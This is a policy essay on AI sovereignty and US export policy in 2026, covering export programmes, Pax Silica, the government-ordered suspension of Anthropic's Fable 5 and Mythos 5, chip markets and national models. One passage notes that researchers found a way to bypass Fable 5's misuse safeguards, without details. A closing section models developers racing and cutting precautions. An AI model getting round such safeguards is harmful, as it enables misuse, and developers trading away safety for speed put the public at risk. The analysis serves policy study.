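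On 16 November 2026 the department approved the first 33 packages. By then it had renamed the scheme the American SI Exports Program, after "Super Intelligence", the administration's new term for AI. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) describes one of the packages, in which the business software company Salesforce offers AI agents that run on its own cloud platform and use its own models or other companies'. A second phase, which opened for applications on 30 November, lets companies seek support for a single deal without offering all five layers. That should suit foreign buyers who want only one American product.

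An approved package still needs a buyer, and even a sale may not show that the programme made a difference. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warned that the programme could approve deals that companies would have pursued anyway. Salesforce says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries, so one more sale would be weak evidence that the programme had changed a buyer's mind.

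The Commerce Department tightened export controls in the same week. On 15 November its Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule to stop people in restricted countries from remotely using advanced American chips in data centres elsewhere. The bureau said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. The rule also requires licences for five more countries, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

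GPPi offers two interpretations of the programme. One is that the administration has not settled on its purpose, because officials who promote exports and officials who restrict them want different things. The other is that the programme is an aggressive instrument of trade policy that would tie foreign companies more tightly to American suppliers. GPPi suspects that both are partly true. The events of November support the first interpretation more than the second, but a buyer has reason to worry either way, because the government could cut it off just as easily in both cases.

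### Pax Silica and the 35 signatures

The State Department launched a separate initiative, Pax Silica, in 2025. Its members cooperate on the supplies that AI needs, including minerals, energy and chips, and try to depend less on China for them. They also get access to shared investment projects. The founding declaration is not binding.

Pax Silica grew at its second summit, in Washington on 25 and 26 June 2026. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) counted nine new members, and MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) counted ten. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, puts the total at 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan. Bean supports the initiative but lists complaints against it, including that it is unfocused, centred on the US and closed to Canada and Mexico.

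So far the money is small. In August the State Department said it wanted to commit up to $50 million to a system that would verify where AI goods come from, so that they pass through ports faster. It will test the system with Panama's ports and customs service, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026). If the system works, it would give Pax Silica members a practical advantage over outsiders, which the declaration alone does not.

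At the June summit, 35 countries, including some outside Pax Silica, also signed a joint statement on AI. According to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026), they agreed to favour regulation that encourages innovation, cooperate on energy and chip supplies, and explore exporting AI stacks jointly. The commitments are loose. In the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, as published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the signatories "express our desire to pursue" a pro-innovation approach, wording that a government could sign without changing any law or contract.

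### The case for buying American

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, made the American case at an AI summit in India in February 2026. He defined real AI sovereignty as "owning and using best-in-class technology for the benefit of your people" while the country sets its own course, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). He told governments to aim for strategic autonomy and fast adoption instead of complete self-sufficiency. On this view, Velmark would be more sovereign with excellent American AI in its hospitals than with a poor model of its own.

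The argument is strong for poorer countries. Kratsios warned that they were already falling behind in adopting AI, and a country that waits years for a domestic model delays the benefits in health care, farming and education. He said American technology would also let them keep sensitive data at home. He announced new help with the cost, including a World Bank fund and loans from several American agencies, and Peace Corps volunteers to help set up systems. The national champions scheme, from the same speech, answers the objection that buying American technology leaves local companies with nothing to do.

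Jacob Helberg, the State Department official in charge of Pax Silica, called the pursuit of digital sovereignty "backward and counterproductive" and "synchronized mediocrity", according to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch*. He prefers "innovation sovereignty" and thinks digital sovereignty would have countries paying to duplicate each other's work, according to Brussels Report (2026). Helberg is right that duplication is wasteful, and Clayton and colleagues agree. But in their model, governments pay for duplicates because they expect the leading power to make demands, and criticizing those governments does not change that expectation.

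Kratsios's definition also does not cover whether the owner of a closed model such as Fable 5 may stop the service. A country can own chips and a downloaded model, but it only rents a closed one. An international agreement could limit the owner's power to cut off access, but Kratsios urged other countries to reject global governance of AI altogether, which would leave them relying on American assurances.

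### The order to withhold Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only selected organisations that defend computer systems could use it.

At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive from the US government. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred every foreign national from both models, including people living in the US and Anthropic's foreign employees. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone worldwide, including Americans. Its older models kept working.

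The government cited national security. Officials feared that hostile users could bypass Fable 5's safeguards, after Amazon researchers reported a way to do so. Anthropic called the finding minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that, in the company's tests, several less capable models could produce the same results, including China's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had a commercial interest in that conclusion. If it is correct, though, the order kept foreigners from using Fable 5 but not from obtaining the capability that worried officials.

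Anthropic complied with the order the same day, but objected that it had no transparent legal process behind it and that the same standard would stop every frontier developer from releasing anything new. Anthropic did not dispute that a government should be able to block an unsafe model.

Talks with the Commerce Department followed. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). These were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Anthropic also trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but refuses harmless requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

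| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 June | The European Commission proposes its Cloud and AI Development Act |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The US government bars foreign nationals, and Anthropic switches both models off worldwide |
| 25–26 June | Pax Silica summit in Washington; the EU joins, and 35 countries sign the joint statement |
| 26 June | The government allows Mythos 5 for selected American organisations |
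| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 becomes available again worldwide |

### What the order taught foreign customers

The directive was not coercion in the usual sense, because Washington demanded nothing from foreign governments and American users lost the models too. The practical damage was probably small, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days. Few organisations can have come to depend on it, and any that had could return to the model they had used the week before.

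Even so, foreign customers learned from the episode that a hosted model could disappear worldwide within hours because of a letter that Anthropic says contained no details. The rule sorted people by nationality, so it treated a German hospital the same as a hostile intelligence service. When access to Mythos 5 began to return, American organisations got it first, and Anthropic was still negotiating access for its international partners at the end of June. According to Bove, Lutnick wrote that the government had spent the two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests. That may have reassured American officials, but it was awkward for any foreign ministry considering the model.

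Buying from a second American developer would have given limited protection. Wingrove and Metz report that OpenAI, at the administration's request, first restricted its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners approved by the US government. A ministry that bought from both Anthropic and OpenAI would have had trouble getting either company's newest model in the last week of June. It would still have had older models from both, and any open-weight model it had already downloaded.

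Anthropic has since promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and to share information about safeguards that fail. This may make another sudden order less likely, because officials can raise objections before customers start using a model. But foreign governments have no part in the arrangement and would benefit only if American officials were satisfied.

### A draft letter about choosing sides

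In July 2026 Xi Jinping, China's president, launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation and promoted Chinese open-weight models as an alternative to American AI. Kazakhstan joined the organisation, and had joined Pax Silica in June. The US had welcomed it as Pax Silica's first member from Central Asia and a source of minerals. Reuters knew of no other country in both groups.

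On 17 August Reuters, in an article carried by TechCentral, described an internal State Department draft of a letter to the 35 countries that had signed the joint statement. Officials wrote that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing" and warned that Pax Silica membership was incompatible with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The letter did not name China. An American official told Reuters that it was meant to make clear "you can't have it both ways".

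The draft had no date, and Reuters could not find out when the department meant to send it or whether the wording might change. The department refused to comment on what it called purportedly leaked documents. It is unclear whether any government received the letter or whether Kazakhstan had to choose. The draft therefore shows what some officials wanted, which may not be what the United States decided.

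The demand for exclusivity was mild. The quoted passages concern membership of organisations, so a signatory could apparently stay in Pax Silica while its ministries used Qwen. The penalty was also light. A country that left Pax Silica would lose some investment opportunities and a seat at the summit but could presumably still buy American AI, whereas the exclusive offer in Velmark's case meant giving up one of the two systems. Expelling Kazakhstan would also have a downside for Washington, which wants Kazakh minerals because China controls most of the world's supply of several of them.

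GPPi describes a much stronger version of the campaign, in which the United States could sell restricted chips or models only to countries that buy American at every other layer, or offer trade concessions to governments that reject Chinese or domestic AI. The first option would threaten access to something buyers cannot easily get elsewhere. In the campaign against Huawei, countries that relied on American military protection were the most likely to refuse Chinese equipment. If the same pattern holds, a real ultimatum would work better on Japan and South Korea than on Kazakhstan, the country that prompted the letter.

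### What governments said and what they signed

The EU protested, and Henna Virkkunen spoke of a wake-up call, but within a fortnight the EU had joined Pax Silica. It signed up on 25 June, while Fable 5 was still unavailable in Europe, and Germany joined the same month. Joining was consistent with the protest because Pax Silica is mostly about minerals and chip supplies, which a government that worries about American models may want all the more.

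The Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act, the EU's main legislative response to dependence on American technology, on 3 June, nine days before the directive, so the bill was not a response to the cut-off. The directive may still help the bill's supporters, much as the Wolfowitz letter gave supporters of Galileo something to quote.

The Gulf states have gone furthest in buying American AI technology. On 23 November the Commerce Department agreed to let Qatar have up to 300,000 advanced chips, worth tens of billions of dollars, by the end of 2028, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). Up to 100,000 are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company. The other 200,000 will go into data centres in Qatar that American companies operate. Qatar may therefore not control two-thirds of this computing power, which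 falls well short of the ownership in Kratsios's definition. American officials will also keep monitoring compliance with the deal's security rules after the chips are delivered.

This deal offers more than the exports programme because the department has agreed in advance to authorise the chips over several years, so a buyer can plan around them. But the figures are upper limits, and the announcement covers only hardware. It does not address whether American developers will keep offering their newest models to Qatari users.

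The United Arab Emirates also signed the joint statement but was more guarded about the June directive. Omran Sharaf, the assistant foreign minister for advanced science and technology, told Axios that his country wanted "strategic autonomy through international collaboration with trusted partners". He said it was too early to tell how decisions like the one on Anthropic would affect the spread of American technology. Emirati companies had already begun adapting to American conditions. In February, the Abu Dhabi AI company G42 proposed a framework for showing that it complied with Pax Silica's security requirements, according to Middle East AI News.

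Japan and South Korea, both close American allies, were already in Pax Silica. The Japanese government stressed cooperation with like-minded countries on AI supply chains, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the second “Pax Silica Summit”* (2026). The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE and US Deepen AI and Technology Partnership at Pax Silica Summit* lists India among the members whose officials met the Emirati delegation. Canada was not a member, so it could not point to membership as reassurance or threaten to leave.

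These are mostly signatures on non-binding texts, which commit a government to little. Spending is a better guide to what a government believes, but it is harder to connect to the June order. Kerry notes that governments were already funding well over 100 national AI projects when Fable 5 returned. Nearly all of those projects must have begun before the order. A government that increases such a budget next year may be reacting to the order or continuing what it had already planned.

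### Whether Washington undermined its own offer

Kerry thinks the administration "set fire to its own strategy". The United States was asking other countries to build on American AI when it showed that it might deny them the best American systems, and it treated allies like adversaries. Kerry expects the distrust to outlast the cut-off, just as distrust after the Snowden leaks outlasted the American reforms that followed.

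Several former officials made related predictions at an event in the last week of June, which Axios covered. Saif Khan, a former adviser to the secretary of commerce, expected much of the world to prefer Chinese open-weight models, at least at the margin. Daniel Remler of CNAS described the AI industry as "frozen in place" while it waited for a more coherent policy. Emily Weinstein, a former Commerce Department official, compared China's approach to Huawei's, since Chinese firms often supply the models with cheap or free infrastructure. She warned that if that infrastructure does not work with American systems, poorer countries could come to depend on China instead.

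The other reading is that allies complained but kept working with the United States because no one else sold anything as good. The EU and Germany joined an American initiative during the cut-off, and Qatar arranged to buy more American chips five months later. GPPi argues that as long as American developers remain ahead, any US administration will be tempted to use access to their technology as both a reward and a threat. It adds that Washington could restrict the most advanced models and still gain from exporting everything else. Foreign users experienced this in June, when they lost Fable 5 but kept Anthropic's older models.

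GPPi also notes that some European companies hope to profit from the exports programme. Nokia, Ericsson, Schneider Electric, SAP and Siemens responded with some enthusiasm when the Commerce Department asked for comments. A German or French government that wanted to depend less on American AI would have to consider domestic companies that expected to earn money from it. Galileo never faced this obstacle, because European manufacturers stood to gain from a separate system.

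So far, governments' actions fit the second reading better than the first, but the evidence is weak. The EU and Germany would have had to start discussing Pax Silica well before the summit, so their joining may show only that they did not consider one directive reason enough to abandon the plan. Membership also requires so little that a government can join and still hedge. Qatar's case is poor evidence about hosted models because it involves chips, which keep working after a directive like the one in June.

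Customers' decisions when their contracts expire would provide better evidence. If European ministries renewed their subscriptions to hosted American models on the old terms, the second reading would look right. If they demanded guarantees of continued service, or began paying to keep an open-weight model ready as a backup, Kerry's fears would look justified even if they still used American models every day, since a backup would reduce American leverage long before American sales fell.

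Growth in the use of Chinese models would be weaker evidence of the directive's effect than either side may claim. Those models were already improving and were still much cheaper, so they would probably have gained users without it. Governments may also start to describe older projects as responses to the events of June 2026, much as people came to describe BeiDou, China's satellite navigation system, as a response to the 1996 Taiwan crisis.

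## What other states can build for themselves

A government that fears another order like the one that switched off Fable 5 can replace some layers of American AI within months. Other layers are out of reach for every country except perhaps China. National AI strategies often obscure this difference. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) compares such strategies with a map of the supply chain that has 14 layers and 137 positions. The strategies tend to name finished products, such as language models, and leave out the materials, chip packaging and networking hardware those products depend on.

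A country can also host part of the supply chain without controlling it. Liu and Turobov link Vietnamese companies to only one position in the chain, but Vietnam hosts four, including factories that assemble and test chips. Swiss-based companies hold nine positions, while Switzerland hosts one. A government may have little say over a factory that a foreign company owns, or over one that a domestic company runs abroad.

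### How China lost American chips and then turned them down

In October 2022 the United States stopped companies from selling China the most advanced AI chips and many of the machines needed to make them. Nvidia designed slower chips that fell within the limits, and a year later the US government tightened the limits to cover those too. Nvidia then made an even slower chip, the H20. In April 2025 the government began requiring a licence for the H20, which halted sales, but it reversed that decision in July. In December President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, which is several times as fast as the H20.

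*Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026) reports that by the time Nvidia won that reprieve, Beijing was encouraging companies to buy Chinese chips instead. Chinese companies also need their government's approval to import the Nvidia chips that American rules allow, according to China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China's AI Chip Market, Nvidia's Share Falls* (2026). American controls are therefore only part of the reason for Nvidia's decline in China.

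Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says the company had about 95% of the Chinese market before the controls. In the first half of 2026 it had 34% and Huawei had 28%, according to IDC, a research firm cited in TechNode's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips to China in those six months, 44% fewer than a year earlier. Huawei shipped 572,000 of its Ascend chips, 86% more than a year earlier, according to AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026). In October, ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) reported that Xu Zhijun of Huawei had said Ascend already outsells Nvidia in China. Xu relied on Huawei's own data, and IDC's count ends in June, so both could be right.

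IDC counted chips, which may differ greatly in computing power. The total computing power of Huawei's output is still tiny compared with Nvidia's, so Huawei can be a close second in China by chip count but have very little to offer Velmark.

Ascend chips are also used less for the most demanding work, training frontier models. Chinese chips had passed half of the domestic market by July, but Nvidia still led in frontier training, according to *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026). Training uses thousands of chips together for weeks, so slow connections and software faults do more harm than when a model answers users' questions. Huawei tries to compensate by connecting more chips. Improving each chip is harder, because the Dutch company ASML is not allowed to sell China its most advanced chipmaking machines.

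Forecasters expect the shift to continue anyway. Deng (2026) reports in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* that Huawei and Cambricon, another Chinese chip designer, are likely to dominate China's AI servers. Analysts cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* expect Chinese suppliers to account for 90% of AI accelerator sales in China.

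### Whether selling more chips would have kept China dependent

Huang wants the US to protect its security but also to compete for Chinese customers. Developers who have written software for Nvidia's CUDA platform are harder for Huawei to win over. On this view, the US gave up that advantage by imposing the controls, and pushed customers who would have preferred Nvidia toward Huawei. Nvidia has an obvious interest in the argument, but the sales figures fit it. IDC's percentages imply that Nvidia's half-year shipments fell by about 530,000 chips while Huawei's rose by about 260,000. Other Chinese designers, including Cambricon and subsidiaries of Alibaba and Baidu, supplied much of the rest. A new chipmaker needs buyers who will accept an inferior product while it improves, and few Chinese companies had reason to do that when they could buy the best.

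Supporters of the controls reply that China was going to build its own chips anyway. Its government set up a national fund for the chip industry in 2014, and Huawei launched its main Ascend training chip in 2019. The controls also limit how much computing power Chinese developers have, which could matter a great deal if the next few years of AI development are decisive. Chinese developers still use Nvidia chips for frontier training, which supports this side, since they would have little reason to go to the trouble of getting them if Chinese chips worked as well.

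The two sides are partly talking about different periods. The controls probably slowed Chinese AI in the short run and sped up the Chinese chip industry in the long run. But the events of 2025 and 2026 weaken the case for selling now. Washington offered China the H20 again and then a much better chip, and Beijing still steered companies towards domestic suppliers, which it had paid to develop and had reason to protect from a returning competitor.

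### Chips and data centres in other countries

No other country is close to replacing American AI chips. A chip factory often costs more than $10 billion (Atlas Institute, 2025) and takes years to build. Japan is trying to build one through a company called Rapidus. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, a Stanford University survey of products sold as sovereign AI (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026), includes France's SiPearl and the Emirati company Mastiska, which are concentrating on chip design. Design needs engineers more than factories, but a designer without its own factory usually depends on TSMC to make its chips, as Nvidia does.

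Data centres are much easier to build, if someone will sell the chips. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) counts 184 government-backed AI projects in 67 countries outside the US and China, and 80% of those added in the first half of 2026 were for infrastructure. The budgets below, which vary enormously, come from CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, the investor Benaich (2025), and Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026).

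| Project | Disclosed cost | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| University of Cape Town | $4.2 million | Shared computing for about 100 users in its first year |
| 1HealthAI, Spain | $97 million | A supercomputer and support for health research |
| Abu Dhabi's sovereign AI cloud | $3.5 billion | A cloud run by Oracle, with more than 4,000 Nvidia chips |
| Stargate UAE | $20 billion | Data centres with American chips and software |
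| EU AI gigafactories | Up to €10 billion of public money, and at least €20 billion hoped for from companies | Up to seven large computing sites |
| Five large American companies in 2026 | Over $700 billion | Capital spending, much of it for AI |

Ten countries account for about 90% of the disclosed investment in CNAS's index, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan alone account for nearly two-thirds. These totals combine announced funding with money governments have already spent. The EU's plans have shrunk. It first spoke of €20 billion for gigafactories and now offers €10 billion in public money.

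Nvidia supplies the chips for 45% of the infrastructure projects, which leaves governments exposed to American export policy even when they have the money to build. Kazakhstan waited a long time for its first supercomputer because of US controls on Nvidia chips, according to Meinhardt and colleagues.

### Why the frontier keeps moving away

The cost of the most advanced models grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). If Velmark took three years to match today's best model, a new one would by then cost the leaders 8 to 43 times as much. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that most states can control where a model runs, how they use it and what happens to their data, but almost none can train models at the leaders' pace.

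France's Mistral is Europe's best-known attempt to build its own AI. It releases models with open weights and sells versions that governments and manufacturers can run on their own machines. By February 2026 its annualised revenue had reached $400 million, according to Sacra's *From Infrastructure to Intelligence Sovereignty*. The five American companies in the table spend $400 million about every five hours. France has also attracted €109 billion in AI investment commitments, according to *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), though money committed to data centres in France does not necessarily pay for a French model.

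Brookings says Mistral relies increasingly on Nvidia for hardware and on Microsoft for financing and customers. Mistral has also begun hosting other developers' models and selling computing capacity. This may be good business, but it makes Mistral less convincing as a replacement for American developers.

### What smaller national models can do

A country may want its own model even if that model is well behind the frontier. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) traces part of South Korea's interest in having its own model to an answer in which OpenAI's GPT-4 described the Dokdo islands as disputed between South Korea and Japan. The South Korean government denies there is a dispute. Singapore had a more practical aim with its SEA-LION model, which reportedly handles Indonesian languages better than leading companies' models.

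South Korea selected five teams to build national models and supplied money, data and computing. One team, led by SK Telecom, trained a model called A.X K1 from scratch. It has 519 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, but uses only 33 billion of them at a time. Training took about 73 days on between 1,024 and 1,536 Nvidia H200 chips, which SK Telecom bought itself. The training text came to about 10 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. A common rule of thumb estimates the computing this required:

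operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens = 6 × (33 × 10⁹) × (10 × 10¹²) ≈ 2 × 10²⁴

That is about a tenth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. A.X K1 was a small effort by frontier standards, but it is not necessarily worse than GPT-4, because developers have since learned to get more from each operation. Velmark could afford a training run of this size, which would have cost between $5 million and $8 million at an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour, not counting staff, data or failed experiments.

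According to its science ministry, South Korea produced eight of the models on Epoch AI's notable list for 2025, compared with 59 from the US and 35 from China. Brookings considers this striking given the difference in resources, though the Korean models do not match the best American and Chinese ones. South Korea also plans to install more than 260,000 Nvidia chips, so its models may improve while its reliance on Nvidia grows.

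India's national AI programme has a budget of about $1.1 billion. The government chose a start-up, Sarvam, to build the country's first home-grown foundation model, and Sarvam now has one with 105 billion parameters, according to Sacra's *$100B sovereign AI boom*. The company specialises in Indian languages and voice assistants, and it promises to process Indians' speech on Indian servers. But Sacra reports that several important public services, including the DigiLocker document store, still run on Amazon's cloud. Those services would remain exposed to an American order even if every Indian ministry adopted Sarvam's model.

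Switzerland's Apertus comes from two public universities and the national supercomputing centre, which worked with Nvidia and the American computer maker HPE, according to *Searching for European Alternatives* (2026). The larger version has 70 billion parameters and uses all of them for each token. It was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so by the same formula it took roughly three times as much computing as A.X K1, despite being much smaller. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus to translate confidential documents, and CNAS reports that it does this better than Meta's Llama Scout, an American model.

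Models trained from scratch now make up about 40% of the national model projects CNAS tracks, a new high. All of them lag far behind the frontier, and about two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters. The Ticino case suggests the gap matters less for a narrow job with good local data. It would matter much more for a ministry that wanted AI to write software or do scientific research.

### What a country gets from adapting a Chinese model

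Velmark could avoid most of the training by downloading an open-weight model and fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on local data. Of the 25 national projects that disclose which model they started from, 14 used Meta's Llama, according to CNAS. Chinese models were nearly absent before 2025, but projects in Egypt, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the United Arab Emirates now use Alibaba's Qwen, and the Chinese company 01.AI helped Kazakhstan build its national model.

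These figures cover only government-backed projects. Chinese models already dominate the wider open-weight market, and some of the Llama projects probably began when Chinese alternatives were weaker, so the Chinese share of these projects may well rise. In July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Woodward and Rogoyski think relying on open-weight models as a backup is both more effective and more exposed to politics than people commonly assume.

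Velmark could keep the copy it had downloaded, but the developer might not release the next version openly, or Beijing might block an open release. A country that builds public services around Qwen may also find them hard to combine with the American export packages, which exclude Chinese models. Kazakhstan may be less protected than countries that use Qwen, since its model reportedly uses a proprietary Chinese base that it may not be as free to reuse.

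Velmark would also need chips. Even if it compressed each of Kimi K3's parameters to half a byte, the model would take up 1.4 terabytes. An Nvidia H200 chip has about 140 gigabytes of memory, so Velmark would need at least ten of them to hold one copy, and more to serve many users. With a Chinese model, the tax office would no longer depend on OpenAI or Anthropic, but it would still depend on Nvidia.

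### Sovereignty as a product

Companies have noticed that governments will pay for independence. Nvidia sells "AI factories", complete data centres, some of which take only 90 days to deploy. Meinhardt and colleagues found them in 25 countries as of June 2026 and cite reports that sovereign AI brings Nvidia about $30 billion, or 14% of its revenue. They also found 18 OpenAI partnerships with individual countries. OpenAI adapts ChatGPT to local languages and public services, and sometimes helps finance data centres, but the country can't inspect or retrain the underlying model.

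Meinhardt and colleagues conclude that such products often "reconfigure, rather than eliminate" dependence on American companies. A country that builds everything around Nvidia would find it hard to change suppliers, and the main alternatives, AMD and Intel, are American too. The supplier's plans can also change, as Britain found when OpenAI shelved a large data centre project there. Using local companies does not fully solve the problem, because every smaller provider in the survey relied on foreign chips, factories, cloud partners or models.

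The survey is selective and relies on public announcements, so it is better evidence of what companies sell than of how dependent their customers have become. Some customers had no AI computing before, so local developers got their first access to it. Yew and colleagues compare the sellers to the foreign oil companies that won exclusive rights to land in the Middle East in the last century. They recommend measuring how much technology passes to the buyer. Velmark could apply this test by asking whether its own engineers could run the system if the supplier left.

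Changing the form of dependence can still be worth the money. Suppose Velmark's tax office replaces a hosted American model with a downloaded one, running on Nvidia chips that Velmark owns and operates. An American order would then block Velmark's next chip purchase but leave the current service running, so Velmark would have years to respond instead of an hour. Velmark gains much less if an American company operates the chips, as with two-thirds of those planned for Qatar.

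### Whether middle powers could build more together

Brookings' *Is AI sovereignty possible?* (2026) treats AI sovereignty as a spectrum and recommends using alliances to spread the risk of depending on others. A later Brookings paper, *Middle power AI agency*, argues that Europe, Japan, South Korea and similar countries can keep a real choice between the US and China only if they act together.

The strengths of Japan, South Korea and Europe fit together fairly well. Japan has robots and decades of factory data, South Korea has memory chips and competitive models, and Europe has money and a large market. Brookings proposes that they share the most expensive parts, such as large training runs and computing, while each country controls its own applications. They would start with AI for places like factories, hospitals and power grids, where buyers may care more about who controls a system than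 about its price. They would have little hope of competing on price, because China already accounted for 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024.

The governments would also sign binding agreements to buy from one another. This is the most promising part of the plan, because European cloud companies have struggled without a guaranteed customer, which Galileo had. It may also be the hardest to agree on, because European governments already compete over where to put data centres and whose company should lead, and the agreements would sometimes require them to choose a Korean or Japanese supplier over a domestic one.

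Money is another obstacle. Brookings estimates that a serious effort would need several hundred billion dollars over several years, while the most plausible European and national sources could provide tens of billions. Its best example of a starting point is Noetra, a Japanese project to build models for robots and industry with investment from 44 companies and organisations. Noetra plans to train the models on about 27,500 Nvidia chips.

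Washington might also object. Brookings points out that the State Department's draft letter on "duplicative initiatives" was worded broadly enough to cover a coalition of American allies. But the US would have reasons for restraint, since it depends on Europe for chipmaking machines and on South Korea for memory. Brookings advises against using those supplies as a threat, because that would invite the confrontation the coalition wants to avoid. It suggests stockpiling chips, writing software that can move between suppliers and keeping open-weight models ready. Velmark could do all three without waiting for a coalition.

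### Which layers are splitting

| Layer | Cost of entry | Time needed | Suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Over $10 billion for one factory | Many years | Splitting between the US and China; concentrated everywhere else |
| Data centres | Millions to tens of billions of dollars | Months to several years | Ownership is spreading, but the chips inside are mostly American |
| Frontier models | Grows two to three and a half times a year | The target keeps moving | Concentrated in the US and China |
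| Smaller national models | Several million dollars for a training run like A.X K1's | Months | Splitting quickly |
| Applications | Low | Weeks or months | Splitting, though many still call an American model |

The AI stack is splitting fastest in the layers that governments can afford to build, but most of those layers still depend on the same chips. If the United States stopped selling AI chips abroad, the Korean, Indian, Swiss and Japanese projects could all keep running on the chips they already had. But they would fall further behind, because none of them could get nearly as many chips from Huawei.

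## What rival developers do to the hope of safety through a trusted few

Most national AI models are well behind the frontier, and some people who worry about AI's dangers would like them to stay there. They hope outsiders can watch a few frontier developers closely enough to keep the technology safe. A country that builds its own AI because it fears being cut off from another country's could add a developer that nobody is watching.

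### What a small group could do, and whose consent it needs

Suppose five companies train every model near the frontier. Inspectors could work on site at each one. A slowdown would need five chief executives to agree, and each could check on the other four. If one company trained a model that was good at breaking into computers, it could keep the model on its own servers, sell access only to customers it had vetted, and close the account of anyone who misused it.

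In 2026 people inside the industry began to ask for parts of this. In July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary, according to Fortune (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators the same access as an employee. Under his plan, developers in democracies would also agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and their governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access.

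On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House accord that calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight, as Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. An agreement among six companies is close to what safety through a trusted few would require, but this one is voluntary and all six companies are American.

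Other countries have to consent too, and the plans differ in how they would get that consent. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, Amodei proposes a coalition of democracies that would coordinate their safety rules and share chips and chipmaking equipment. Each member would keep full authority over its own affairs, and Amodei hopes the whole world will eventually join. The coalition would also make staying outside steadily less attractive. In one passage Amodei would deny the supply chain to everyone outside the coalition, and in another only to adversaries. A country like Velmark, which is neither a member nor an adversary, would be cut off under the first version but not the second.

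Velmark could refuse to join, but under the stricter version it would lose its chips. In Clayton and colleagues' model, this kind of threat drives governments to build alternatives. Amodei offers members shared chips and a faster spread of AI's benefits, but he doesn't guarantee that they would keep access to the best models.

A joint international project would require more of governments, which would merge their most advanced AI work in one laboratory. In the strictest versions, nobody else could train models that advanced. Each government would have to give up its own frontier project and trust that it would keep a say in the shared one. Some researchers would prefer an agreement not to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, until someone can do it safely. Such an agreement would need the consent of every state able to build superintelligence.

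China's consent to safety limits is the hardest to get. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei wants the US to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. China might agree if it feared an accident enough, but because it cannot buy the best chips, it has reason to suspect that a safety limit is another way to keep it behind.

### Why a close follower makes the leader less careful

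*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how rivals affect a developer's precautions. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

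Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards that team. At *e* = 0 it does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

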